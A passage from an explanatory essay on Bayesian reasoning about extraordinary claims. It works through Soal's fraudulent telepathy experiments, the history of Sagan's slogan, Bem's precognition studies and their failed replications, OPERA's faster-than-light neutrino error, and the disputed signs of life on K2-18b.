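| 1,000 | 50% | 50% | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 99.9% | about 1 in a million |
| 10¹³⁶ | practically zero | 99.9999% | about 1 in a million |

The data make telepathy a thousand times more probable, but they also make an undetected error about a thousand times more probable, so error remains a million times likelier than telepathy. At Mrs Stewart's rate of success, about 1,600 guesses are enough to reach the third row, and the other 35,000 make almost no difference. In the same way, a shared cause of mistakes limits how much a thousand witnesses can add to the first few.

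The weakest assumption is that errors predict the data as well as telepathy does. Few particular mistakes would produce a success rate of 25.36%, and a critic could accuse Jaynes of choosing an error to fit. But telepathy in general does not predict that rate either. A telepath might be right 90% of the time, and Jaynes had already given the telepathy hypothesis the most favourable rate he could. The result depends on how much better telepathy predicts the data than an error does. If the data were a thousand times more probable given telepathy, the upper limit on the probability of telepathy would rise from one in a million to about one in a thousand, which is still not enough for belief. Jaynes also thought there might be a hundred error hypotheses worth considering, each initially more probable than telepathy.

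### What Soal did to the records

Soal seemed an unlikely fraud. In the 1930s he had collected over 120,000 guesses, found nothing, and ridiculed other people's successes. A notice of a later investigation, the Society for Psychical Research's *Dr Soal*, describes him as seeming the embodiment of a cautious scientist. He brought witnesses to his tests of Shackleton and posted copies of the score sheets to C. D. Broad, the Cambridge philosopher who had criticised Hume's argument about miracles in 1917. Broad was convinced, and in 1944 published a paper on Soal's "experimental establishment" of telepathy that reached into the future.

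*S.G. Soal* (Scott, 1988) describes how the case collapsed. In 1955 a critic, G. R. Price, showed that Soal could have cheated with the help of two other participants. The next year Soal admitted that he had lost the original records. In 1960 he had to publish an accusation that he had suppressed by threatening to sue. A participant, Gretl Albert, had reported seeing him change ones into fours and fives on a score sheet. Scott and a colleague, P. Haskell, later found statistical signs of such changes in three of Shackleton's 40 sittings, including the one Mrs Albert attended. In 1978 the statistician Betty Markwick found that Soal had reused long sequences of target digits and inserted extra digits into them, nearly all of which matched the guesses.

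That evidence concerns Shackleton, but Jaynes was discussing Mrs Stewart. Markwick and Donald West, a researcher at the Society for Psychical Research, began examining her records in 2000 and published their findings in 2018. According to West's article in the Psi Encyclopedia, most of the score sheets were not originals. Writing on one sheet had dented the blank sheet beneath it, which showed that Soal had copied them out in order from a single pad. Some witnesses' signatures were crude imitations, and Bateman said his own was forged. The few original sheets contained altered target digits.

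The evidence that Soal forged records is very strong, but how he raised Mrs Stewart's score is less certain. The most obvious alterations did not change the total, and only hid that the targets were not properly random. Markwick thinks Soal also swapped her guess sheets for false ones, because some of the digits that produced correct guesses differ slightly in ink or alignment. West concludes that nobody can trust any of these experiments.

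Jaynes knew of earlier evidence against Soal, but his argument did not depend on it. He was right to think an undetected error was more likely than telepathy, even before anyone knew what the error was.

### What would break the deadlock

Evidence can help decide between telepathy and error only if one of them predicts it better than the other. Jaynes gives an example from his work with a student, G. L. Bretthorst. They found a way of analysing signals that separated frequencies far better than the usual method. He thought other scientists would have believed them at once if they had announced a 50% improvement, but they announced an improvement of several orders of magnitude, and people took them for charlatans. More of their own results would not have helped much. They convinced the doubters by giving away their computer programs and letting them try the method on any data they liked, a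 test that a charlatan's program would have failed.

For telepathy, the equivalent is to let other people run the tests. Suppose several laboratories each have an independent one in a thousand chance of making an undetected error that looks like telepathy. The chance that three laboratories all make one is one in a billion, the same as the prior for telepathy, so three successes would make the two explanations equally probable. A fourth would put the odds at about 1,000 to 1 in favour of telepathy. A mistake that all the laboratories shared, such as a faulty way of shuffling the cards, would bring the limit back. Other psychologists later tested Daryl Bem's precognition experiments in this way.

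Soal avoided independent tests of his subjects. Psi Encyclopedia reports that a co-worker, K. M. Goldney, had little success persuading him to let others test Shackleton. For the Stewart experiments he replaced her with Bateman, his former student, saying that he preferred "an atmosphere free from suspicion". The only other experimenter to test Mrs Stewart, Gaither Pratt in America, found nothing above chance. Her scores had already fallen in Soal's last sessions, so a defender can say that she had lost her powers by then, which makes Pratt's result weaker evidence than it would have been earlier.

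### How the same report can drive people apart

Jaynes thought that two people who see the same evidence often do not end up closer together, in a passage reprinted by Stults (2009), in *Converging and diverging views*. People who read about Soal's experiment learn only that a researcher claims Mrs Stewart scored 9,410 under proper conditions, and their response depends on how far they trust researchers of that kind.

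Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a one in a thousand chance of an undetected error, but Anna's prior for telepathy is one in a hundred and Ben's is one in a billion. After reading about Mrs Stewart, Anna is 91% confident of telepathy, while Ben thinks its probability is one in a million. They began one percentage point apart and now differ by 91 points, although neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

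Jaynes also held that a report can push a sceptic away from the conclusion its author intended. A commenter on Stults's blog objected that this would be irrational, since even a dishonest opponent is slightly more likely to make a claim if it is true. That is usually so, and Ben's credence does rise in the telepathy table, but there are exceptions. Suppose a company announces, without being asked, that its finances are sound. One investor thinks that sound companies do this 10% of the time and troubled ones, fearing exposure, 1% of the time. Another thinks that sound companies seldom bother, and reverses the figures. Both were 90% confident beforehand that the company was sound. The announcement raises the first investor's confidence to about 99% and lowers the second's to about 47%.

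Jaynes used this to explain why public arguments can split a country into two camps, as happened over Alfred Dreyfus, the French army officer wrongly convicted of treason in 1894. He thought scientists agree more easily because they trust one another, and he estimated that a reported experiment turns out to be wrong only about once in a decade. That estimate was far too low, since many published results fail when others repeat the experiments. In politics, almost everybody suspects almost every source. Tversky and Kahneman had taken experiments on reasoning as evidence that people do not think like Bayesians, but Jaynes suggested that even people who hardened their views might be reasoning as Bayesians.

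His argument shows that polarisation can be rational, but not how often it is. A person may distrust a newspaper because it has often been wrong, or only because it keeps printing things they dislike. If someone dismisses reports because they conflict with an opinion, and then becomes surer of that opinion because so many reports against it have proved untrustworthy, they have counted the same opinion twice.

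### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

Sceptics usually sum up this kind of caution in a slogan made famous by the astronomer Carl Sagan, "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". In the usual account, Sagan took the slogan from the sociologist Marcello Truzzi, and the idea goes back to Laplace and Hume. *Wonderful Phenomena Demand Wonderful Evidence* (Loxton, 2012) accepts this account but finds the details more complicated.

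Laplace wrote in 1814 that the more extraordinary a fact is, the stronger the proof it needs. The encyclopedia article *Extraordinary claims* lists a similar remark by Thomas Jefferson from 1808. According to Big Think, the Swiss psychologist Théodore Flournoy paraphrased Laplace in 1899, writing that the evidence for a claim should be "proportioned to its strangeness". That wording is often attributed to Laplace himself.

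Truzzi and Sagan both helped found an American committee for investigating paranormal claims in 1976. *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* quotes Truzzi's version from the first issue of his journal *Zetetic Scholar* in 1978: "An extraordinary claim requires extraordinary proof". *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a discussion on the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces Sagan's version to the *Washington Post* of 16 December 1977. But O'Toole (2015), in the same discussion, mentions a Truzzi quotation from 1975, so Truzzi was probably first. Truzzi said he based the phrase on Hume's remarks about proportioning belief to evidence. Sagan's television series *Cosmos* spread it in 1980.

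In Bayesian terms, a claim is extraordinary if its prior odds are very low, and evidence is extraordinary if its likelihood ratio is high enough to overcome those odds. As with the test for a rare disease, the ratio depends mostly on how rarely the evidence would appear if the claim were false, so the evidence doesn't have to look spectacular.

People who use the slogan rarely mean anything so exact. In 2016 the geologist David Deming complained that Sagan had never defined "extraordinary", and that people used the slogan to dismiss research merely because it was unusual. Deming wanted to keep the word for claims that a huge body of existing evidence directly contradicts, which he took to be Hume's meaning, and not apply it to ideas that are merely new or rejected by most experts. He held that "extraordinary evidence" should mean a very large number of observations, not a special kind of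 evidence.

His definition of an extraordinary claim is sensible, and it requires the doubter to say what the contrary evidence is. His definition of extraordinary evidence is too simple. Soal had 37,100 observations, but nearly all of them added very little evidence because the same error could have produced them all.

McMahon, in *Carl Sagan was wrong*, objects that ordinary evidence can prove a very strange claim. His example is that you regularly breathe in molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. That breath contained about 10²² molecules, and the atmosphere holds about 10²² breaths of air, so once the molecules had mixed evenly, each lungful contained about one of them. Anyone can check this with a textbook. But the claim seems improbable only until one does the sum. The sizes of a breath and the atmosphere already make it probable, and the textbook rests on a very large number of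 experiments. McMahon's example shows that a claim can sound odd without conflicting with what we know.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on whether a claim is its own evidence

In 2007, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the slogan on the blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson argued that people seldom make extraordinary claims without good reasons, so the fact that someone has made one is already strong evidence for it. Yudkowsky agreed that such claims "are always extraordinary evidence but sometimes they are not extraordinary enough".

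He explained this by comparing two kinds of story. People do sometimes lie about a death in the family, but he had never heard of anyone lying about a cup of coffee that broke the law of conservation of energy, so the coffee story is stronger evidence than the family story. He would still reject it, for reasons that some invented figures make clear. Suppose a relative's death has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and the chance that a friend would falsely report one is one in 100,000. If she says that her uncle has died, the odds are about 100 to 1 that he has. For the coffee story, suppose the chance of a false report is only one in a billion, but the prior is one in 10²⁰. Her report makes the event about a billion times more probable, which raises its probability to only one in a hundred billion.

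Hanson replied that the slogan is useful mainly where people are especially prone to make false claims. He thought low priors and false claims tend to go together, but that the false claims cause the trouble. Yudkowsky thought we have other sayings for that, such as "whoever pays the piper calls the tune" when a drug company pays for a favourable study. People ask for extraordinary evidence when someone claims that humans can predict a device driven by random noise, even if nobody suspects a lie.

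The prior and the chance of a false report both affect the result, so Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about which one usually decides it. Lotteries support Hanson, because we can believe a report of a very improbable number as long as false reports of that number are rarer still. But Yudkowsky is right about violations of well-tested laws. However rarely people make a particular false claim, there is always some chance that they are joking, ill or confused, and that chance does not shrink in proportion to the prior.

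### How common is strong evidence?

Hanson's view gets some support from ordinary conversation. Mark Xu points out that at most about one person in a million has his name. Yet when he introduces himself, people would probably bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says "Mark Xu". His introduction must therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 20 million. Looking up a capital city or asking whether a friend can juggle provides similar evidence. Xu concludes that extraordinary evidence may be more common than people think.

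Commenters on his essay explain why this does not make miracles easy to establish. One would be suspicious if Xu had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, even though both names are rare. The philosopher William MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when it is improbable and another explanation that is not too improbable predicts the same evidence. Here, the other explanation is that Xu is joking. Price's lottery number 1 was fishy in this sense, but number 1500 was not.

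Another commenter, Marcello Herreshoff, supposes that one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forged licence. Looking at licences could then never make you more than 99.9% sure of anyone's name. Jaynes found the same kind of limit for telepathy, but below 50%. When someone tells you their name, two words can raise its probability from one in a million to very likely, because few people lie about their names. With telepathy, the possible errors are more probable than the claim from the start, so the limit is far too low to justify belief.

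### UFOs, the Bank of Japan and existential risk

The philosopher David Thorstad applied the slogan to Hanson's own claims about UFOs. Hanson had written that people have reported over 100,000 UFOs since 1940, and that at least a thousand of these cases have strong witnesses or physical evidence and involve objects with amazing abilities. He did not think that mistakes and hoaxes could explain them all, so he gave substantial weight to the idea that some were advanced devices belonging to secret groups, on Earth or beyond it. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, objects that Hanson gives no real argument against the usual explanation, that the reports are mistaken, and only tells readers who disagree to pay more attention. He adds that Hanson does not explain why UFOs deserve more credence than ghosts, which Hanson rejects even though they also have witnesses.

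Thorstad is right that Hanson leaves out a crucial step, which is to estimate how often mistakes and hoaxes produce striking cases. A thousand striking cases out of 100,000 is one in a hundred, and people selected these cases as the most impressive. If mistakes and hoaxes produce striking cases that often, a thousand of them are no surprise, and another thousand would not help. Hanson could strengthen his argument by showing that sightings later traced to ordinary mistakes almost never looked so impressive. Thorstad has no such figure either, and relies mostly on the fact that mistakes explain other paranormal beliefs.

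He also criticises Yudkowsky for being confident, after reading economics blogs, that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars. Even Scott Sumner, the economist Yudkowsky relied on, thought that figure was too high. The claim conflicts with expert judgement but not with any law of nature, so it is not extraordinary by Deming's definition. Thorstad's objection is better without the slogan. A rise in growth after the policy changed is weak evidence for the claim, particularly since Japan's economy had already been growing.

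Thorstad finally applies the slogan to claims common in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Its members often hold that humanity now faces a very high risk of extinction or permanent collapse, that this risk may soon fall by many orders of magnitude, and that artificial intelligence and the world economy may grow extremely fast. He calls these claims extraordinary because most observers find them so. Their view is a reason to ask for arguments, but it does not establish how improbable the claims are. We have seen countless people stay dead, but we have no comparable record of civilisations surviving new technologies. The slogan applies more strongly to the combined claim that risk is high now and will soon be very low, since each extra condition makes the whole less probable.

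### Reasonable resistance and dogmatism

Jaynes wrote that experiments like Soal's could never convince him. He can hold this view without dogmatism if his credence in an undetected error falls as the experiments pass checks. If it stayed the same however many checks they passed, "some undetected error" would be an excuse that works against any evidence at all, as a believer in telepathy might say. Suppose investigators examine an experiment in a way that would expose nine errors out of ten, and find nothing. A reader whose credence in an error was one in a thousand should lower it to about one in 10,000, and the limit on their credence in telepathy rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. Passing further checks of different kinds would raise it again.

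Sceptics may also reserve some credence for errors that nobody has thought of, as Broad's story of the Russian eggs suggests they should. But they have to decide how much before they see the results. If they think of a new possible error only after the known ones have failed to explain the results, its probability must come out of the credence they reserved. Otherwise they could keep inventing errors indefinitely.

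Scott describes the same habit among believers. When he and Haskell confirmed what Mrs Albert had seen, nearly every parapsychologist who commented rejected the finding. After Markwick's paper, most accepted that Soal had cheated, but many suggested that some of the data might still be genuine, and most insisted that they had been right to reject the earlier evidence. They also argued that other sciences survive fraud. Scott answers that fraud in those sciences does not put the existence of the subject in doubt. His stronger point is that the remaining ESP experiments were less carefully controlled than Soal's, so anyone who had thought that Soal's precautions made fraud very unlikely should have become more doubtful about those experiments.

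In the 1950s Soal tested two thirteen-year-old Welsh cousins for telepathy, and their scores were spectacular even after he had caught them signalling with coughs and creaking chairs. Colleagues wanted to put the boys in separate houses, but according to the Psi Encyclopedia, Soal resisted, saying that changes tended to inhibit the effect. When the BBC filmed the boys with equipment that could detect a high-pitched whistle, they scored no better than chance, and the explanation given was that they had already lost their ability. Either excuse could be true, but if telepathy works only when nobody is checking for tricks, it predicts the same results as trickery, so no experiment could give anyone a reason to prefer telepathy to trickery.

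## Three extraordinary scientific claims put to the test, 2011 to the present

Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, encouraged others to repeat his experiments and offered them his materials, whereas Soal had kept other researchers away from his star subjects. Bem's *Feeling the Future* (2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants on precognition, the supposed ability to sense events that have not happened yet. In the first, 100 students saw two curtains on a screen and guessed which one had a picture behind it. The computer chose the picture's position only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, the students guessed correctly 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With other pictures they did no better than chance.

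Other experiments reversed the order of a standard procedure. In the last two, students saw a list of words, took a surprise memory test, and only then practised half of the words. On the test, they had remembered more of the words they would later practise than of the others.

Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results by psychology's usual standard, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Bem calculated that chance would produce combined results this extreme about once in 75 billion tries.

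### Two priors for precognition

The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and three colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal. They thought precognition extremely improbable from the start, and illustrated this with a credence of one in 10²⁰. One of their reasons was that casinos still make money. A gambler who could foresee red or black as well as Bem's students foresaw erotic pictures would beat the roulette wheel. A believer might answer that precognition works less well in casinos because roulette is less exciting than erotic pictures.

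They also argued that the evidence was weak whatever one's prior. They calculated Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios averaged over all the effect sizes a hypothesis allows. Of their ten tests, one gave substantial evidence for precognition, three gave substantial evidence against it, and six gave little evidence either way.

Bem and two statisticians, Jessica Utts and Wesley Johnson, objected to the effect sizes in this average. Wagenmakers and colleagues had used a standard formula that gave a 57% chance that the effect was larger than 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists call large, and a 6% chance that it was larger than 10, which is absurd. The effect in Bem's experiments averaged 0.22. When Bem, Utts and Johnson assumed that the effect was 90% likely to be smaller than 0.5, the nine experiments together favoured precognition by 13,669 to 1.

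The students' guesses about erotic pictures show how much this choice matters. They made 1,560 such guesses and got 828 right. Suppose that precognition gives people a hit rate of *h*. Each correct guess is then *h* ÷ ½ = 2*h* times as probable as it would be by chance, and each wrong guess is 2 − 2*h* times as probable. If the guesses are independent, the Bayes factor is:

**B = (2h)⁸²⁸ × (2 − 2h)⁷³²**

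| Hit rate that precognition is assumed to give | What the 1,560 guesses favour |
|---|---|
| 50.1% | precognition, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 51% | precognition, by 5 to 1 |
| 53% | precognition, by 19 to 1 |
| 55% | precognition, by 6 to 1 |
| 57% | chance, by 7 to 1 |
| 60% | chance, by about 240,000 to 1 |

Someone who spreads their expectations evenly over hit rates from 50% to 55% gets a Bayes factor of about 11, while someone who spreads them evenly from 50% to 100% gets about 1.2, which is almost no evidence, because most hit rates in the wider range fit the results very badly. Bem, Utts and Johnson were right that any effect was likely to be small, since a large one would have been obvious long ago. But researchers should choose the range before seeing the results, because a range chosen to suit them makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

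The size of the effect is a separate question from whether precognition exists. A factor of 13,669 would raise Jaynes's prior of one in ten billion for telepathy to only about one in 730,000. The factor also compares precognition only with chance, and does not account for the possibility that the experiments were flawed.

### What happened when others repeated Bem's experiments

FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists eight attempts to repeat Bem's work, of which seven failed and one gave mixed results. In 2012 Stuart Ritchie, Richard Wiseman and Christopher French reported three attempts to repeat the last of Bem's word experiments, with 150 people in all. If there were no effect, results at least as favourable to Bem as theirs would occur 83% of the time. Jeff Galak and colleagues ran seven larger experiments on the same effect, with 3,289 participants,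 and found no effect either. The journal that had published Bem turned down the paper by Ritchie and his colleagues because it did not publish replications, although it later published Galak's. When a journal publishes a positive result but not the failed attempts to repeat it, a false claim looks better supported than it is.

By 2015 Bem and three colleagues had pooled 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and calculated a Bayes factor of about five billion in favour of precognition. Someone who took this figure at face value, having started with a prior of one in a billion, would have thought precognition about five times as likely to be real as not.

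The Transparent Psi Project, led by Zoltan Kekecs of Lund University, then repeated Bem's first experiment. A panel of believers and sceptics agreed on the design in advance, the software sent each result to a public archive as it came in, and outside auditors checked the work. Just over 2,000 people made about 37,800 guesses about erotic pictures. Kekecs and colleagues reported in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science* (2023) that 49.89% of the guesses were correct.

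By the same calculation, these guesses favour chance over a 51% hit rate by about 10,000 to 1, and over a 53% hit rate by about 10³² to 1. They barely distinguish chance from a 50.1% hit rate, so a believer can still claim an effect that small. But Bem's 1,560 guesses gave almost no support to such a small effect, so the believer would lose the original reason for believing.

The Skeptic's *The Transparent Psi Project* complains that the failed replication made far fewer headlines than Bem's original claim. *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018), on the blog Replication Index, blames questionable research practices for Bem's results and takes the project as indirect confirmation. The project shows that the original hit rate was wrong or depended on something nobody has identified, but it cannot show how Bem got it. Flexible analysis is the most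 plausible explanation, but a run of luck followed by selective publication could produce some of the same pattern.

### The neutrinos that arrived early

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration, a group of physicists with a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, announced that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. Neutrinos are particles of very small mass that pass easily through rock. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, sent a beam of them through 730 km of the Earth's crust to the detector. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 thousandths of a second. The neutrinos seemed to arrive about 61 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. The result was six standard deviations (six sigma) from the speed of light, and particle physicists usually require five sigma before they announce a discovery.

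Chance would produce a six-sigma result like OPERA's about twice in a billion tries, yet most physicists expected a mistake. Special relativity, which makes the speed of light a limit, had passed a century of tests. In 1987 detectors had also recorded neutrinos from an exploding star about 168,000 light years away, a few hours before astronomers saw its light. If those neutrinos had beaten light by the margin OPERA reported, about one part in 40,000, they would have arrived roughly four years early. They had about a thousand times less energy than OPERA's, so OPERA's might still have outrun light. But Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that faster-than-light neutrinos with OPERA's energies would shed most of their energy on the way, and ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, found no sign of this energy loss.

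The possible errors were also easy to imagine. Light travels 18 metres in 60 nanoseconds, so a mistake of that length in the distance, or a small fault in the clocks at either end, would have been enough to explain the result. OPERA's physicists said they could not find a mistake and asked others to look for one.

Some critics suspected an error in the statistical analysis. Each pulse of the original beam lasted about 10,500 nanoseconds, so the physicists could not tell when each neutrino had left and had to work out the travel time from the pattern of arrivals. In the autumn of 2011 CERN sent much shorter pulses, and 20 neutrinos again arrived about 62 nanoseconds early. This answered the statistical objection, but the physicists were still using the same clock.

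Early in 2012 they found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal from a GPS receiver to the detector's main clock was not properly connected. The bad connection delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock ran late and recorded the neutrinos as arriving too early. A second fault, in the clock's own frequency, had a smaller effect in the opposite direction.

Physicists checked OPERA's clock against that of a neighbouring detector, LVD, using old records of fast particles from cosmic rays that had passed through both detectors. OPERA's clock had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds in the middle of 2008 and stayed that way until the end of 2011. The comparison did not involve the neutrino beam, so the match is very hard to explain except by the cable.

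The corrected version of *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011) uses 15,223 neutrino events and gives an arrival time consistent with travel at the speed of light. CERN provided a special beam for a repeat measurement in May 2012. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012) gives the difference from light's arrival time as 0.6 nanoseconds, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.4 and a systematic uncertainty of 3.0. Other experiments at Gran Sasso got similar results from the same beam, according to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013).

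OPERA's original uncertainty of 10 nanoseconds covered only the errors that the physicists knew about, so it left out the fault in a cable they believed was working. If a physicist thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that such a complicated timing system has an unnoticed fault of this size, and a one in a million chance that neutrinos outrun light, the fault is about 10,000 times more likely, however many neutrinos the detector counts.

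### Possible signs of life on K2-18b

The planet K2-18b has about 8.6 times the mass of the Earth and orbits a small red star every 33 days. When it passes in front of the star, its atmosphere absorbs some of the starlight. Each gas absorbs particular wavelengths, so the planet looks slightly larger at those wavelengths, and astronomers can use this to try to identify the gases. In 2023 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge used the James Webb Space Telescope to study the planet and reported methane and carbon dioxide. They think it may have an ocean under an atmosphere of hydrogen.

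In *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues reported a new observation, at longer infrared wavelengths, of a single pass of the planet in front of its star. They claimed "three-sigma" evidence of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), or both. On Earth, living things produce these gases, mostly in the sea.

The team began with a model of the atmosphere containing 20 gases, and only DMDS stood out. When they removed it, DMS stood out instead, because the two absorb similar wavelengths. When they removed both, no gas did. They then compared a model containing only methane and carbon dioxide with models that added one or both sulfur gases. The Bayes factor in favour of the sulfur gases was between 17.5 and 68, depending on how the team processed the observations.

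Critics had reasons to start with a low credence. To maintain the reported amounts, life on K2-18b would have to produce sulfur gases at about 20 times the rate of life on Earth. Astronomers had also misidentified a gas on this planet before. Welbanks, Nixon and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Detecting Gases in Exoplanet Atmospheres*, note that four analyses of a Hubble spectrum had reported water vapour at 3.3 to 3.9 sigma. Webb's better observations showed that the gas was methane. Still, the claim is much less extraordinary than precognition or faster-than-light neutrinos, since life on another planet would break no known law of nature.

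### Whether there is a signal, and of which gas

Other astronomers doubted that the spectrum had any features to explain. Welbanks and colleagues found that a flat line, meaning no detectable gases, fitted the published spectrum adequately. Madhusudhan and colleagues had preferred their model to a flat line at 3.4 sigma, but a flat line can fit adequately even when another model fits better.

The result also depends on how astronomers group neighbouring wavelengths before analysing them. Madhusudhan and colleagues tried groups of three different widths and got similar results each time. But *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (2025) found that only one in eight of the groupings supported either sulfur gas, and concluded that the signal is an artefact. Luque and Piaulet-Ghorayeb, in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b* (2025), analysed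 all the Webb observations together and found no statistically significant evidence for either gas.

The two sides disagree widely about how much more observing is needed. Madhusudhan and colleagues thought one to three more passes would raise the evidence to four or five sigma. Luque and Piaulet-Ghorayeb estimated that it would take about 25 more just to reject a flat line at three sigma. Passes occur every 33 days, so observing 25 in a row would require more than two years.

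If there is a signal, it may come from another gas. Welbanks and colleagues found that several other gases fitted the data as well as the sulfur gases did, including propyne, a hydrocarbon found in the atmospheres of Jupiter and Saturn. When they put 21 gases into one model, none reached two sigma. They also explain that nobody can check every possibility, because even ten gases can make 1,024 combinations, which gives 523,776 pairs to compare.

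Madhusudhan's group replied with a wider search, testing 661 molecules (Pica-Ciamarra, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Search for Trace Molecules*). They concluded that only DMS did consistently well in both the old and the new observations, although in the old ones this depended on how they lined up readings from different detectors. They used a threshold below the usual one for moderate evidence, to allow for errors in the calculation.

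In September 2026 the group compared ten planets in *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets* (Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2026). The spectrum of K2-18b resembled those of two similar planets, TOI-270 d and TOI-732 c, but not those of the other seven. The group think the signal is probably real, because a fault in the instrument should affect all kinds of planet and random noise should not make three similar planets look alike. This is the best reply so far to the objection that the signal is noise, though the resemblances are not strong. Random spectra would match as well as those of K2-18b and TOI-270 d about 2% of the time, and as well as those of the other two pairs 3% and 10% of the time.

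The survey gives much less help to DMS. These are the Bayes factors for adding one gas to methane and carbon dioxide on K2-18b, for the two versions of the spectrum that the group published in 2025:

| Gas | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroethane | 25 | 81 |
| Methacrylonitrile | 13 | 18 |
| Propyne | 12 | 16 |
| DMS | 9 | 16 |

Chloroethane fits best, but on Earth it is mainly an industrial chemical, so few people would conclude that it is there. Binet and colleagues reason in the same way about another planet, WASP-17 b. The gas that best fitted its spectrum was sulfuryl chloride, which nobody has found in nature, and they think clouds of silicate particles are a more likely explanation. They are right, so the Bayes factors alone cannot identify a gas. Someone also has to judge how plausible each gas was beforehand, and the case for DMS is open to challenge on that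 point.

Even a firm detection of DMS would not establish life. Chemists have made the gas without living things, by passing ultraviolet light or electric sparks through mixtures of simpler gases, and there is evidence of it on a comet. Madhusudhan and colleagues reply that it breaks down quickly and comets could not deliver enough. *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (2026) combines climate models with new laboratory measurements of the two sulfur gases, and supports an explanation of the planet's atmosphere that needs no DMS. It is still unclear whether the gas is there, and the evidence for life is weak.

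### Why three sigma does not mean 0.3%

Cambridge University's press release about K2-18b said the observations had reached three sigma, meaning "a 0.3% probability that they occurred by chance". The 0.3% is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the claim is false. Many readers would take it to mean that the claim was 99.7% likely to be true, but that probability also depends on how probable the claim was to begin with, as with the test for a rare disease.

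Suppose scientists test 1,000 claims, of which 10 are true. Their tests detect 80% of true claims, and false claims pass by chance 0.3% of the time. The scientists will announce about 8 true claims and 3 false ones, so more than a quarter of their announcements will be wrong even though every one met the 0.3% standard. If only one claim in 1,000 were true, most of the announcements would be wrong.

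For K2-18b the 0.3% was too low even as a significance level. Kipping and Benneke (2025), in *Exoplaneteers Keep Overestimating Sigma Significances*, explain that the team had converted Bayes factors into sigmas with a formula that gives only an upper limit. For a result with significance level *p*, the Bayes factor can be at most:

**B = −1 ÷ (e × p × ln p)**

A significance level of 5% therefore corresponds to a Bayes factor of at most about 2.5, which is weak evidence. The statisticians who derived the formula wanted to warn scientists about this. Astronomers then used the formula backwards, reporting a Bayes factor of 21 as three sigma when it should have meant at most three sigma. Benneke had helped to introduce this conversion to the field in a 2013 paper that mistakenly said "at least". He and Kipping now recommend quoting the odds. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance* (2025)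 finds the same error in many papers on planets and brown dwarfs, though some detections are strong enough to survive the correction.

The lowest Bayes factor for K2-18b, 17.5, would raise the probability of the sulfur gases from 50% to 95%. A starting probability of 1% would rise to 15%, or to 41% with the highest factor, 68. These figures assume that the only alternative is an atmosphere whose spectrum shows nothing except methane and carbon dioxide. Including propyne and the other rival explanations would lower them.

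### Lowering the chance of a false report

| | Precognition | Faster-than-light neutrinos | Sulfur gases on K2-18b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the original evidence | About 1 in 75 billion by chance | Six sigma | About three sigma at most |
| How improbable beforehand | Extremely | Extremely | Moderately |
| Main rival explanation | Flexible analysis and selective publication | A fault in the timing | Noise, or another gas |
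| Result of further tests | No effect in a much larger experiment | Speed of light, within a few nanoseconds | Undecided |

The two claims with the most impressive statistics failed, and the one with the least impressive is still open. These are only three cases, but they fit Jaynes's point about telepathy that ruling out luck does not rule out error.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before collecting any results, reduces errors that come from choosing among analyses. A researcher who tries ten independent analyses at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false positive, compared with 5% for a researcher who has committed to one. The benefit may be large, since the Society for Psychical Research's *Transparent Psi Project* reports that psychologists who tried to repeat a hundred studies from 2008 succeeded with only 36% of them.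 But preregistration would not have prevented OPERA's error, which came from a loose cable.

Independent instruments guard against faults of that kind, just as separate laboratories would in tests of telepathy. The repeat of the neutrino measurement with short pulses in 2011 used the same clock, so it repeated the mistake. Reanalysing the K2-18b spectrum can expose a bad choice of method, but every new analysis still uses the same few hours of observation from April 2024, when the planet passed once in front of its star.

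It also helps to name a particular error, because people can then test for it. If the loose cable was to blame, there should have been a shift of a certain size between certain dates, and LVD's records showed one. Biot could likewise search the factories near L'Aigle for the source of the stones. The rivals to DMS are specific gases that each absorb slightly different wavelengths, so better observations could separate them. As of September 2026, Binet and colleagues knew of no plans for another mid-infrared observation of K2-18b. One was planned for TOI-270 d, and Webb was also due to observe three other planets of the same kind.
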